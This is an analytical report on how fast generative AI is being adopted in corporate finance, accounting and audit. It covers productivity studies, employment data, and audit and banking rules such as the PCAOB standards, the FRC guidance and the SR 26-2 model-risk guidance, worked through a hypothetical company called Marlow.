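Individual accountants took up AI faster than their predecessors took up spreadsheets, even if the Ipsos sample overstates the figure by twenty percentage points. They had an easier start because they already owned computers and many chatbots were free. Finance departments got at least as far with generative AI in about three years as organisations did with robotic process automation (RPA) in eight. The comparison of use at scale is weaker, because Deloitte counted automations while KPMG's respondents chose their own stage of adoption.

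The argument's first premise is that back offices adopted earlier technology slowly. The table's figures for first use give this little support, especially where one person could decide to adopt the technology. The figures for scaled use support it better, since none is above 34%, but the table has no such figures for spreadsheets or the first wave of ERP, both of which eventually became routine. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 also makes departments look slower to adopt agents than they have been, because the agents that might run a whole close are far newer than ChatGPT, whereas a robot in 2020 did much the same job as a robot in 2012.

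## What generative AI has changed in output, time and jobs

Few departments use generative AI for most of the work it suits, so its effects on output and staffing should still be small. One field study links it to a much faster monthly close and more clients per accountant, although the accountants who chose AI may already have been faster. Most other evidence of benefits is managers' opinions. Employment of clerks and accountants has changed barely faster since 2022 than before. Hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI has slowed, and economists disagree about why.

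### Accountants who use AI and accountants who don't

The best field evidence so far is a 2026 study in the *Journal of Accounting Research* by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, who worked with a company that sells AI accounting software to accounting firms. According to *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, their early outline of the project, the software classifies transactions, records accruals and reconciles accounts, which is much of the work on day 2 of Marlow's close.

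MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* describes a paper based on hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and mid-sized firms and surveys of 277 accountants. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economist's blog post that quotes the paper at length, dates the surveys to November 2024 and March 2025 and notes that nearly all respondents used the partner company's software. The table compares AI users with non-users. The figure for billable hours comes from PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?*, and the others come from the blog post.

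| Outcome | AI users compared with non-users |
|---|---|
| Clients supported per week | 55% more |
| Billable hours | 21% more |
| Share of working time spent on data entry | 8.5 points lower among extensive users, or about 3.4 hours in a 40-hour week |
| Different accounts used in the ledger | 12% more |
| Monthly close | 7.5 days sooner |

AI users closed a month's books about 14.1 days after the month ended, 35% sooner than non-users, who took about 21.6 days. The AI users were still far slower than Marlow's five-day calendar. The same 35% reduction would save a firm on that calendar less than two days, and even that is doubtful because some of the five days are spent waiting for the bank's records and for approvals.

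Faster data entry can't explain most of the difference in clients. Suppose each client needs the same amount of other work, such as reviews and phone calls, whether or not the accountant uses AI. Let s be the share of the week that a non-user spends on data entry. Other work then takes 1 − s of a non-user's week and 1 − s + 0.085 of a user's, and it has to grow by 55% to serve 55% more clients:

1 − s + 0.085 = 1.55 × (1 − s), so s ≈ 0.85

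For faster data entry alone to explain why AI users had more clients, non-users would have to spend about 85% of their time on data entry. Even if AI users worked 21% longer, in line with their extra billable hours, the share would have to be about 70%. Either AI sped up other work too, or the users had smaller clients, or accountants with long client lists had more reason to try AI.

The 12% gain in ledger detail is ambiguous as well. If Marlow split its repairs account into one for machines and one for buildings, its managers would learn more about their costs. But the measure counts accounts, so it would rise just as much even if the software wrongly put half the machine repairs under buildings.

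In *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), a plan filed in a public trial registry, Choi and Xie acknowledged the problem of self-selection, since the firms in their data had chosen to use AI. They proposed to test about 100 accountants, half with AI and half without. In a pilot, participants randomly assigned to use AI classified transactions faster and more accurately. This is good evidence that AI speeds up one routine task, but it doesn't show that AI caused the earlier close.

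More experienced accountants used AI more for classifying transactions and less for accruals, which need more judgement. They also stepped in when the software reported low confidence in an answer, whereas junior staff tended to accept the answer and gained less from it, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. At Marlow, a junior clerk might let a doubtful $4,800 accrual through, and the reviewer would have to catch it on day 3.

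### Bank profits and the first mention of AI

A company's profits are easier to observe than its accountants' hours, but it is harder to tell when the company adopted AI. *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) counts a US bank as having adopted AI from the first quarter in which its filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission contained any of a list of keywords. The main comparison is between ten banks that first used such words in 2023 and 36 that never did, with the 36 weighted so that their earlier profits resemble those of the ten.

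Kikuchi estimates that adoption cut return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' money) by 4.28 percentage points. The full-sample average was 10.8%, so the estimate implies that adoption cut a typical bank's profit by about two-fifths. Return on assets fell by 0.46 points, or about $27 million a year for the median bank, which had $5.8 billion in assets. That is far more than a bank of that size seems likely to have spent on generative AI in 2023.

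A second, quarter-by-quarter calculation for the banks gives a different result. Relative to the comparison group, the adopters' return on assets was about 0.10 points lower in the quarter before the first mention and 0.30 points higher in the quarter of the mention. Kikuchi reads this as a J-curve, in which profits fall while a firm invests and then recover.

There are several reasons to doubt that AI caused the jump. Software seldom pays for itself in the quarter a firm starts using it, and the simplest AI projects in finance take nine or ten months to show a return. Managers also write quarterly filings after they know the quarter's profit, so a good result may have encouraged some of them to write about new technology. The keywords include "digital transformation" and "automated underwriting" as well as "ChatGPT", and a bank can mention any of them without using generative AI, or use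 generative AI for a year without mentioning it. Finally, the adopters' profits were falling behind before the first mention, so part of the rise may be an ordinary rebound from a few bad quarters.

With only ten adopters, one merger or one large loan loss could also move the average. Kikuchi repeated the analysis with a false adoption date in 2020 and with randomly chosen adopters, and neither check produced a significant effect. These checks make a chance result less likely, but they can't show that a bank began using the technology when it first mentioned it. Even with accurate dates, the results would reveal little about finance, audit or compliance, because a bank's profit depends mainly on its lending.

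### Time saved and time spent checking

Accountants save time only if checking the AI's work takes less time than doing the work themselves. Datarails, which sells financial planning software, commissioned a survey of 270 finance leaders at American companies with more than 1,000 employees (*Finance Teams Now Spend a Quarter of Their Week Fact-Checking AI*, 2026). *CFOs spend 26% of time checking AI outputs, survey finds* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that an average of 26% of the workday went to verifying or correcting AI output, and that 8% of respondents put the share above half.

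That is about ten hours in a 40-hour week, roughly three times what the extensive users in Choi and Xie's study saved on data entry. If both figures held for the same people, AI would take up more of their time than it saved. The ten hours probably include reviews that staff would have done anyway, since supervisors checked clerks' entries long before AI.

A department can spend a high share of its time on checking and still save a lot of time overall. Suppose Marlow's clerks spend 10 hours a month drafting 40 accruals and a supervisor spends two hours reviewing them, so checking takes 17% of the time. If the assistant drafts all 40 and a clerk spends five minutes checking each one before the supervisor's usual review, the work takes 5 hours and 20 minutes. All of that time is checking, but the total is less than half the original 12 hours. If each check took 15 minutes, the department would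 save nothing. The survey didn't measure how long the same work took before AI, so nobody can calculate the net saving from it.

The answers about trust are more informative. Only 4% of the finance leaders would let AI handle the month-end close without oversight, and 5% would accept reports for the board without human review. Three-quarters gave the lack of an audit trail as their main reason for hesitating, slightly more than the 71% who worried about accuracy. 65% complained of confident answers based on the wrong data, and 56% said colleagues had received materially different answers to the same prompt on the same data. Reviewing one good answer isn't enough if the next run may produce a different one. These results suit a company that sells software for organising financial data, and everyone in the sample already used AI.

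Gartner's March 2026 survey of finance leaders shows the same gap between use and results. Marco Steecker, the Gartner analyst who presented it, warned finance chiefs not to "mistake activity for impact". Of the organisations that had adopted AI, 66% listed greater efficiency as a top benefit. Respondents rated forecasting and generating insights among the uses with the least impact, although forecasting is one of the most common uses of AI in finance.

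Gartner (2026) offers an explanation based on the same survey, in which about 45% of AI investment in finance leaned towards productivity and only 20% of projects leaned towards better decisions. It argues that the benefit of a faster task often levels off unless the firm then changes a decision or the way the department works. Marlow's half-hour per person per week is a saving of this kind.

Finance chiefs who use AI more widely are happier with it. In a 2026 Bain survey of 102 finance chiefs, 31% rated the outcomes of AI as strongly positive. The share was 41% among those who had put some type of AI fully into production and 25% among those still running pilots. Bain concludes that the return depends on scale. Good results may also lead to wider use, because firms expand the projects that work and leave the disappointing ones as pilots.

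### Clerks and accountants since 2022

Bookkeeping clerks do much of the work that AI accounting software automates. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their employment to fall by 85,600 between 2025 and 2035, or about 0.6% a year. It fell faster, by about 1% a year, while spreadsheets were spreading, so the Bureau is not forecasting an AI shock.

The number of full-time clerks began falling well before ChatGPT, according to annual data on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. It fell from 1,112,000 in 2000 to 978,000 in 2003, and by 2014 it was a quarter below its 2000 level. By 2025 it had recovered slightly, so the whole net loss since 2000 occurred at least eight years before ChatGPT. The series' yearly swings could still hide a small effect of AI.

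Employment in accounting firms has shifted towards other jobs. CPA Trendlines' *CPAs Not Wanted* finds from official figures that firms providing accounting, tax, bookkeeping and payroll services had 8.8% more jobs in total in 2025 than in 2021.

| Job in accounting firms | Jobs in 2025 | Change since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants and auditors | 330,500 | +1.2% |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 98,500 | −3.6% |
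| Tax preparers | 72,250 | −8.6% |
| Sales representatives | 28,010 | +77.7% |
| Software developers | 11,640 | +60.1% |

The loss of clerks averages 0.9% a year, again close to the old rate. CPA Trendlines sees a deliberate move away from accountants, whose average pay in these firms fell by 7% after inflation. The fall in pay makes a simple shortage of accountants a less likely cause, but the comparison starts more than a year before ChatGPT, so it can't separate AI's effects from changes already under way.

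More recent employment figures show no clear break. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Accounting, Tax Preparation, Bookkeeping, and Payroll Services* (2026), employment in these firms stayed between 1.126 million and 1.134 million from October 2025 to February 2026. Accounting Today's *Accounting lost 5,400 jobs in May despite positive employment report* reports that accounting employment fell about 0.5% in May 2026, while employers across the economy added 172,000 jobs, but a first estimate for a single month is weak evidence of a trend.

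The number of credit authorisers, checkers and clerks fell much faster. According to the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, it dropped by 26.2% between May 2022 and May 2025, the largest fall among 18 occupations highly exposed to AI. Interest rates also rose steeply in that period, which probably left fewer loan applications to check.

About 10% of the accountants in Choi and Xie's survey used AI daily. If each saved 8.5% of working time and employers turned all of it into job cuts, accounting employment would fall by less than 1%. In the 2026 survey of chartered accountants, 41% used AI daily, and the same assumptions would give a fall of about 3.5%. Employers would be unlikely to turn every saved hour into a job cut. In the Datarails survey, 60% of finance leaders said they were moving staff to higher-value work, while 3%, or about eight people, said they were cutting full-time jobs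 because of AI.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employers can reduce staff without dismissing anyone. The Bureau expects about 144,100 openings for bookkeeping clerks each year, all to replace people who leave, so firms could cut more than 9% of these jobs in a year by leaving those openings unfilled. An early effect of AI is therefore more likely to appear in the hiring of young people than in total employment.

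In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this effect in payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025.

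Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. The gap among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring and was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded technology companies and accounted for remote work and rising interest rates.

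They nevertheless call their results descriptive and make no claim about cause. The gap shrinks when they allow for the education each occupation requires, some exposed occupations had diverged from the others before ChatGPT, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. Employers had also stopped recording job titles, or had never recorded them, for about 30% of the sample, and the researchers filled in what they could from each worker's other records.

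Other economists disagree about how much of the gap is due to AI. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reviews studies in which the effect becomes considerably weaker after allowing for remote work, and others that find no distinct fall in junior hiring after language models arrived. In one study it cites, covering 110 economies, job advertisements fell in more exposed occupations, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that these jobs were already in decline before ChatGPT was released. National studies in Denmark and the United States, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found no link between AI and overall employment, although a British study found that highly exposed firms had slowed their hiring, especially of juniors.

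*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews the objection that a general hiring freeze can look like a cut aimed at young workers. Suppose Marlow has 20 staff aged 22 to 25, five of each age, and each year hires five new graduates to replace those who turn 26. If it stops all hiring for a year, this group shrinks by 25% to 15, while the older group gains five. This effect can explain the payroll result only if hiring slowed more in exposed occupations than elsewhere. Rising interest rates might have caused that at first, but the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked.

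None of these figures is specific to accounting. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) warns against using the payroll result as a forecast for accountants or investment bankers, but notes that many junior finance jobs consist of the information processing that language models speed up. It also cites a study in which an AI assistant helped novices most, which would make junior staff more valuable. Among accountants, however, Choi and Xie found that experienced staff gained more. If that holds generally, accounting firms have a stronger reason to hire fewer trainees.

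AI's effect on jobs for junior auditors is even harder to determine. The Bureau counts auditors together with accountants, and fewer graduates were entering the profession before AI could have affected hiring. A fall in the number of 23-year-old auditors could mean that fewer graduates wanted the jobs or that firms offered fewer of them. Researchers would need yearly data on both vacancies and hires at audit firms to tell which.

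### Measured, reported and unmeasured effects

The measured effects come from firms' existing records. Accounting software recorded the ledger detail and closing dates, and payrolls recorded the fall in young workers' employment. Both sets of records show differences between groups, but only the small pilot experiment assigned AI at random. Kikuchi's study also uses measured bank profits, but its adoption dates are guesses based on keywords.

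All the evidence on time spent on checking, efficiency and the value of AI projects comes from surveys of managers. Choi and Xie's figures for clients and working hours also appear to be self-reported by accountants. Executives' reports deserve particular caution because few executives have a record of how long the same work took before AI.

Nobody appears to have measured how much AI shortens the close at a large listed company, whether it leads to more or fewer errors in published accounts, or how many hours it saves in an audit or compliance investigation once staff have checked the results. Choi and Xie's surveys ended in March 2025, so they also can't show how the agents of 2026 affect the close. Marlow's ledger already records who made each entry and when, so Marlow could measure the effect on its own close by giving the assistant to a random half of its sites and comparing the two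 groups' closing dates and later corrections over the next year.

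## How rules and accountability delay, limit or hasten adoption

Marlow could try its assistant at half its sites without asking anyone outside the company. An agent that reconciles the bank account alone and posts the corrections would need more preparation, because its work goes straight into books that officers certify and auditors test. That extra preparation is an example of institutional friction. Rules can affect adoption in three ways:

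- Delay: a firm has to meet a requirement before it can use the technology.
- Ceiling: a person has to review or sign the work, however good the machine is.
- Acceleration: a rule obliges firms to use a technology by a certain date.

Because a delay ends, a forecaster can account for it by moving the predicted adoption date later, but a limit on adoption can last indefinitely and reduces how much the technology saves.

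### An agent that reconciles Marlow's bank account

Suppose Marlow's bank record has 3,000 lines a month, and ordinary software matches 2,900 of them to the ledger. Clerks investigate the other 100, such as an unrecorded fee or a single payment for two invoices. The agent would take over this work, which takes the clerks about 33 hours at 20 minutes per line. A supervisor then spends three minutes on each correction, or five hours in all.

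Marlow's managers assess its controls each year under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and at larger listed companies the outside auditor also gives an opinion on those controls. The main control here is the supervisor's review. The auditor will also look at the general controls over the software, such as who can change the agent's instructions, give it access to the bank's data or approve a new version of the model. Marlow must also keep the agent from approving its own entries, under the same segregation-of-duties requirement that left many software robots idle.

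Neither the Act nor the auditing standards set a waiting period, so the delay depends mostly on when in the year the agent is ready. Auditors commonly test a monthly control two to five times, and the control has to be working at the year-end. If Marlow runs the agent alongside its clerks for the first three closes of the year and switches in April, the auditors can choose from nine live closes. If the agent is ready only in November, they will have two, and a cautious controller would probably wait until January.

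Generative AI also lacks an advantage that ordinary software has in audits. Under the US standard for auditing internal control, an auditor can test an automated control once and rely on the result in later years, provided that nobody has changed the program and the general controls work. The standard allows this because a program treats the same input the same way every time. An agent may resolve the same discrepancy differently from one run to the next, so one successful test proves much less. Marlow could recover part of the advantage by adding fixed rules around the agent, such as a program that rejects any entry that doesn't balance or doesn't cite a bank line.

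The auditor also needs evidence that the bank's record is genuine. The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, amended its evidence standard, AS 1105, to cover electronic information that a company receives from outside and passes to its auditor. The auditor has to understand where the information came from and how the company handles it, and then test either the information or the relevant controls. The amendments apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (CAQ, 2025). The official notice was published in July 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), so auditors had about 17 months to prepare.

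In September 2025 the PCAOB issued a policy statement on when it would accept an audit without that separate test. It would do so, for example, if the auditor concludes there is no more than a remote possibility that someone has altered the information in a way that makes it unreliable. That conclusion is easier to reach if Marlow's agent can read the bank's file but can't write to it. Restricting the agent this way takes almost no work if Marlow does it from the start, but a good deal more if it waits until an auditor raises the matter in December.

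Documentation requirements can also discourage auditors from using AI in their own work. CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1*, an article from the California accountancy society, reports that PCAOB inspectors have criticised firms that used AI to pick out unusual journal entries. The firms hadn't recorded how they calibrated the algorithm, what data it used or how they dealt with false alarms. Missing records are a deficiency even if the algorithm picked the right entries. A PCAOB board member has warned that inspectors could ask for so much documentation that AI costs more to defend than a manual sample.

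### The same agent in a bank

Marlow isn't a bank, so rules on model risk don't apply to it. Model risk is the danger of losses from decisions based on a faulty or misused model. Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets buys the same agent. From April 2011 the main American guidance on model risk was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance in parallel. On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

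The new guidance describes how a bank should manage a conventional model, such as one that estimates loan losses. Independent experts challenge the model's assumptions, validators normally test it before its first use, and staff compare its predictions with actual outcomes. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete if it limits the model's use or monitors it more closely. The agencies set no timetable, and they expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say the guidance isn't enforceable and that a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it.

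The revised guidance does not cover the reconciling agent. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to decide on suitable controls. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the revision, said the agencies planned to ask the industry about AI "in the near future".

It is unclear whether this gap speeds up adoption. Regulators have said they want banks to use the technology. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a law firm's note, quotes an OCC report as saying that banks may consider using generative and agentic AI more widely for material financial decisions. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expects banks' other risk practices to support adoption. But *Regulators'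 guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, objects that bankers now have to settle many hard questions themselves.

Bank regulators had begun to raise AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), citing six people familiar with the matter, report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks by October. A bank that expects questions but has no standard to point to may well do more checking than a clear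 rule would have required.

The OCC (2026) has since given its own examiners a framework for generative and agentic systems. It calls them "Super Intelligence", the US government's term for artificial intelligence since an executive order of October 2026. The OCC suggests classifying a system's risk by the possible consequences of failure, the system's authority and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts memos. By that reasoning, the bank could adopt the reconciling agent quickly if the agent only proposed corrections, but would need stronger controls once the agent posted them.

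### The Financial Reporting Council's guidance of March 2026

The UK's audit regulator, whose 2025 review found that most large firms didn't measure whether their tools improved audits, has given the most detailed account of how auditors can rely on generative AI. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) presents it as the first such guidance from any audit regulator in the world. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) divides the risks to audit quality into three:

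- Deficient output: the tool gets something wrong, for instance by inventing a fact or leaving one out.
- Misuse of output: the tool is right and a person misreads the result. An auditor might ask a tool to find leases in a set of contracts, take its answer for a full summary, and miss a clause that obliges the company to pay for something else.
- Non-compliant methodology: the audit firm's own procedures let staff use the tool in a way that fails to meet auditing standards. A tool may score every one of a company's transactions, for example, but tell the auditor less about each than a traditional test of a sample would.

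An interviewee in *How helpful is FRC guidance on generative and agentic AI*, published by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), expects misuse to take firms the most work because they have to address it through training. Better models wouldn't remove the risk of misuse, and might increase it if auditors became less alert.

The FRC suggests that firms certify each tool for a particular use by examining its design, prompts and sources and testing its answers on ordinary and awkward cases. Before full certification, a firm may release a tool to a few teams, which often still do the traditional work in full. Certification takes much the same work however many audits the tool is used on. If it takes 2,000 hours, a firm that uses the tool on 1,000 audits spends two hours per audit, and a firm that uses it on 20 spends 100. The delay will therefore probably be longest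 at small audit firms.

A firm may also need to certify a tool again when an update materially changes its performance. If certification took four months and a better model came out every six, the firm would be one version behind two-thirds of the time. This lag would recur with each new model but wouldn't grow.

The FRC holds audit firms and the partners in charge of each audit fully responsible however autonomous their AI tools become, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley's *Navigating Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Accountants outside audit may soon have a similar statement. ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit* reports that a group of British and Irish accountancy bodies published a draft in June 2026 under which AI tools don't reduce an accountant's personal responsibility.

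Accountability doesn't set how many hours a person spends checking, however. The FRC accepts that reviewers may do less when a tool performs consistently well in testing and staff know how to use it. It even accepts a higher risk of faulty output if the procedure as a whole leaves less risk of a wrong audit opinion than the alternatives. Some American firms had taken a stricter line two years earlier, telling the PCAOB that supervisors should review AI-assisted work as diligently as any other, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *How Auditors Are Currently Using Generative AI* (2024).

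At Marlow, the choice between those two approaches matters more than the agent's speed. The supervisor signs the reconciliation either way. If she still spends three minutes on each of 100 corrections, the monthly work falls from about 38 hours to five, and no improvement in the agent can reduce it further. If she reviews only the 20 largest or least certain corrections, it falls to one hour.

### The US audit regulator and the EU's AI Act

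The PCAOB has been slower than the FRC. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025) reports that board member Christina Ho conceded in November 2025 that the PCAOB had fallen behind, and called for clear principles on how firms should validate and document AI. A speaker at the PCAOB's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025) warned that the regulator could inadvertently discourage useful technology. A year later, the agenda in the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* has no project for an AI auditing standard. Staff plan to write guidance on how auditors should treat AI in their own work and in a client's financial reporting, but have set no date. Hood's *PCAOB's Logothetis* (2026) reports that the board's chair, Jim Logothetis, expects AI to strengthen accounting but to do only part of an auditor's job.

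The EU's AI Act covers AI across the economy and puts its heaviest obligations, including human oversight, on a list of "high-risk" uses. In finance, that list includes scoring individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life and health insurance, but not detecting financial fraud or matching bank lines to a ledger. A European subsidiary of Marlow could therefore use the agent without meeting those obligations, but a bank that used AI to decide on personal loans would have to meet them.

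| Measure | Date | Effect on an agent that reconciles accounts |
|---|---|---|
| PCAOB's amended evidence standard | Fiscal years from 15 December 2025 | Auditors examine how the company handles the bank's data |
| FRC guidance | March 2026 | None directly, because it covers auditors' own tools |
| US guidance on model risk | 17 April 2026 | None, because it excludes generative and agentic AI |
| PCAOB's amended standard on audit firms' quality control | 15 December 2026 | None directly, because it covers how audit firms manage their work |
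| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 in the original law; Parliament and member states have backed 2 December 2027 | None, because reconciliation isn't on the list |
| PCAOB staff guidance on AI | No date | Likely to cover a company's use of AI in its reporting |

Almost all the friction that Marlow's agent faces comes from older rules on controls and evidence, not from rules about AI. Those older rules would also apply to a new clerk or a new spreadsheet. If a government repealed every AI-specific measure in the table to speed up adoption, it would therefore hardly affect the close.

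### Rules that forced new technology on accountants

Governments have also made finance departments adopt technology by law. The US Securities and Exchange Commission required listed companies to tag each figure in their accounts with a standard code so that a computer can recognise it as, say, revenue. Several European countries have required electronic invoices, which reach the customer as structured data instead of paper or an image.

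| Mandate | Decision | First firms | Remaining firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged accounts, United States | January 2009 | Periods ending after 15 June 2009, for the largest companies | Periods ending after 15 June 2011 |
| Electronic invoices between businesses, Italy | December 2017 | January 2019, for most businesses | January 2024, for the smallest traders |
| Electronic invoices, Germany | March 2024 | January 2025 for receiving; January 2027 for sending, if turnover exceeds €800,000 | January 2028 for sending |
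| Electronic invoices, France | September 2021 | July 2024, later moved to September 2026 | January 2026, later moved to September 2027 |

Italy's mandate applied to most of its businesses about a year after it became law, less than half the 31 months that the average firm waited for a benefit from an ERP system. The table also shows that mandates can take effect slowly. France postponed its start by more than two years, and Germany gave small firms nearly four years to prepare. Unlike these dates, the year-2000 deadline could not be postponed.

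Electronic invoicing changed accountants' work more than tagging did. A company can comply fully with a tagging rule by closing its books as before and then having a contractor add the tags, which makes the close no faster. With an electronic invoice, nobody has to read the amount from a page and type it in. More than half of the finance professionals in Bain's survey worked in departments without basic tools for paying suppliers, and those departments would have to get such tools to comply with an invoicing mandate. The mandate also creates the digital records that robots needed and that AI agents can use.

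Tax authorities issued these mandates because they wanted to see sales as they happened, and the Securities and Exchange Commission because it wanted accounts that investors could compare by computer. Regulators do not yet have a comparable reason to require AI in closing the books. Such a requirement is most likely to come through audit, where regulators might stop accepting small samples if they came to regard testing every transaction as normal.

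### Whether regulation is the main brake

When surveyed about what slows them down, finance leaders don't usually put rules first. *AI Ambition Outpaces Data Readiness in Tax and Finance Functions* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the accounting firm EY found weak data and outdated operating models to be key barriers. Gartner's surveys pointed to skills and data, and Deloitte's surveys on robots pointed to fragmented processes. All three firms sell help with such problems, though they also sell help with regulation.

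If audit rules were the main cause of the gap between trying AI and gaining from it, the gap should be much smaller in departments that aren't audited. But the figure in Deloitte's robot surveys, which covered all departments, still stalled at 13%, and nine in ten of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey, from firms of every kind, saw no effect on productivity. Most of the economy shares this lag, so finance's special rules aren't needed to explain it.

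Even so, surveys probably understate the effect of the rules. Finance departments began with forecasts and document searches, which auditors don't test, so the obstacles they report are those of lightly regulated work. Audit firms show the same pattern. According to CalCPA, they largely believe that existing standards don't hinder them, but they use generative AI mostly for research and drafting and have barely begun to use it for testing a client's figures. Surveys can also class regulatory obstacles as technical ones. In the Datarails survey, three-quarters of finance leaders gave the lack of an audit trail as their main reason for hesitating, but finance departments need the trail largely because auditors and regulators ask for it.

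Uncertainty about the rules may hinder adoption more than the rules themselves. MindBridge, which sells software that scores transactions for risk, cites a study in a PCAOB release that found that doubt about how regulators would react significantly hindered adoption. The company has an interest in making this point, but it gives a concrete example. Auditors still don't know what they may conclude about transactions that a tool scores as low-risk, a question that a few pages of guidance could settle.

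The evidence suggests that problems with data, skills and untidy processes have been the main obstacle to AI in finance so far, and that rules are a larger obstacle to letting agents change the official books. Nobody has measured the two separately for the same task.

### If the agent made fewer mistakes than the staff

A very reliable agent would shorten the delay but couldn't abolish it, because Marlow would still have to show that it was reliable. Suppose the agent makes an error in a fraction p of cases. The chance that it gets n cases in a row right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below p, a tester needs a run of correct answers long enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

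(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If Marlow's clerks get one difference in 100 wrong, the agent has to resolve about 300 without a mistake to show that it does better. At 100 a month, that takes three monthly closes. Showing an error rate below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 cases, or two and a half years of live work. Marlow could finish much sooner by testing the agent on differences from past years, since five years of records would supply 6,000. The length of the delay then depends on whether auditors accept tests on old records and how closely next year's problems resemble last year's.

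The ceiling would persist because it depends on who answers for the accounts. An officer, unlike an agent, can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false report. However, checking every entry would eventually add more errors than it removed. Suppose the agent gets one entry in 1,000 wrong, and a reviewer catches 80% of errors but wrongly changes one correct entry in 500. Over 1,000 entries she removes 0.8 errors on average and adds two, leaving 2.2 errors instead of one. A sensible regulator would let her stop checking every entry, and the FRC's guidance already gives auditors a basis for reviewing less. She would still sign, and would need to understand the process well enough to answer for it.

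Of the three effects, hastening adoption is the most likely to grow, because regulators' own interests would change. Once an AI agent had been shown to find more errors than a team of clerks, an audit firm that still relied on manual samples would have to explain why. A regulator could turn that expectation into a rule with a deadline, and the precedents suggest the rule would apply to most firms one to six years after the decision.

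## Whether earlier office software is a fair guide to advanced AI

Premise 3 of the argument from slow back offices is that advanced AI is comparable to the earlier technology. If it is, forecasters can use the ERP and RPA records to estimate roughly when AI will affect finance, audit and compliance. The main objection is that people had to adapt those earlier technologies to each organisation, whereas AI may be able to do that work itself.

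### The case for the comparison

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case that earlier technology is a fair guide to AI in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They argue that invention, product development and adoption each move at their own speed, and that a better model doesn't change how fast people's habits or firms' procedures change. Developers also learn what a product needs by watching people use it, and they have to learn in small steps where errors have serious consequences. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because their developers had to learn safely on real roads.

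Some of this learning may have to happen separately in every organisation, because much of what staff know is unwritten. Marlow's clerk may know that one contractor always bills a month late and another rounds up his quotes, and an outside developer can't train a model on that.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since extended the argument in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers published there, Narayanan splits adoption into an early phase, when people try the tool, and adaptation, when organisations rebuild their work around it. He thinks adaptation takes decades and has not really started even among programmers, who took up AI early. He expects AI agents sold as "drop-in replacements" for workers to disappoint, as electric power disappointed owners who had not yet redesigned their factories.

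The sociologist Paul Attewell proposed a more specific mechanism in *Technology Diffusion and Organizational Learning* (1992), a study of business computing. He argued that firms usually hear about a complex technology long before they can run it. The know-how is hard to pass from one firm to another, so firms put off bringing the technology in-house until they can learn to run it. Meanwhile, they can buy the results from a specialist. For example, a firm without a computer could send its payroll to a service bureau, then install its own computer once the machines had become easier to use.

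Attewell's account fits the office technologies well. An accountant could pick up VisiCalc from a colleague, so it spread quickly. Most firms could not configure an ERP system on their own, so they paid consultants to do it.

### Agents that do the implementation

Attewell's theory also implies that firms stop waiting once know-how is easy to acquire, and an AI that could adapt itself to a firm would make it very easy to acquire. *Lab vs. Life*, Second Thoughts' review of the Princeton essay, predicts that believers in rapid change will argue that AI can adapt itself in this way.

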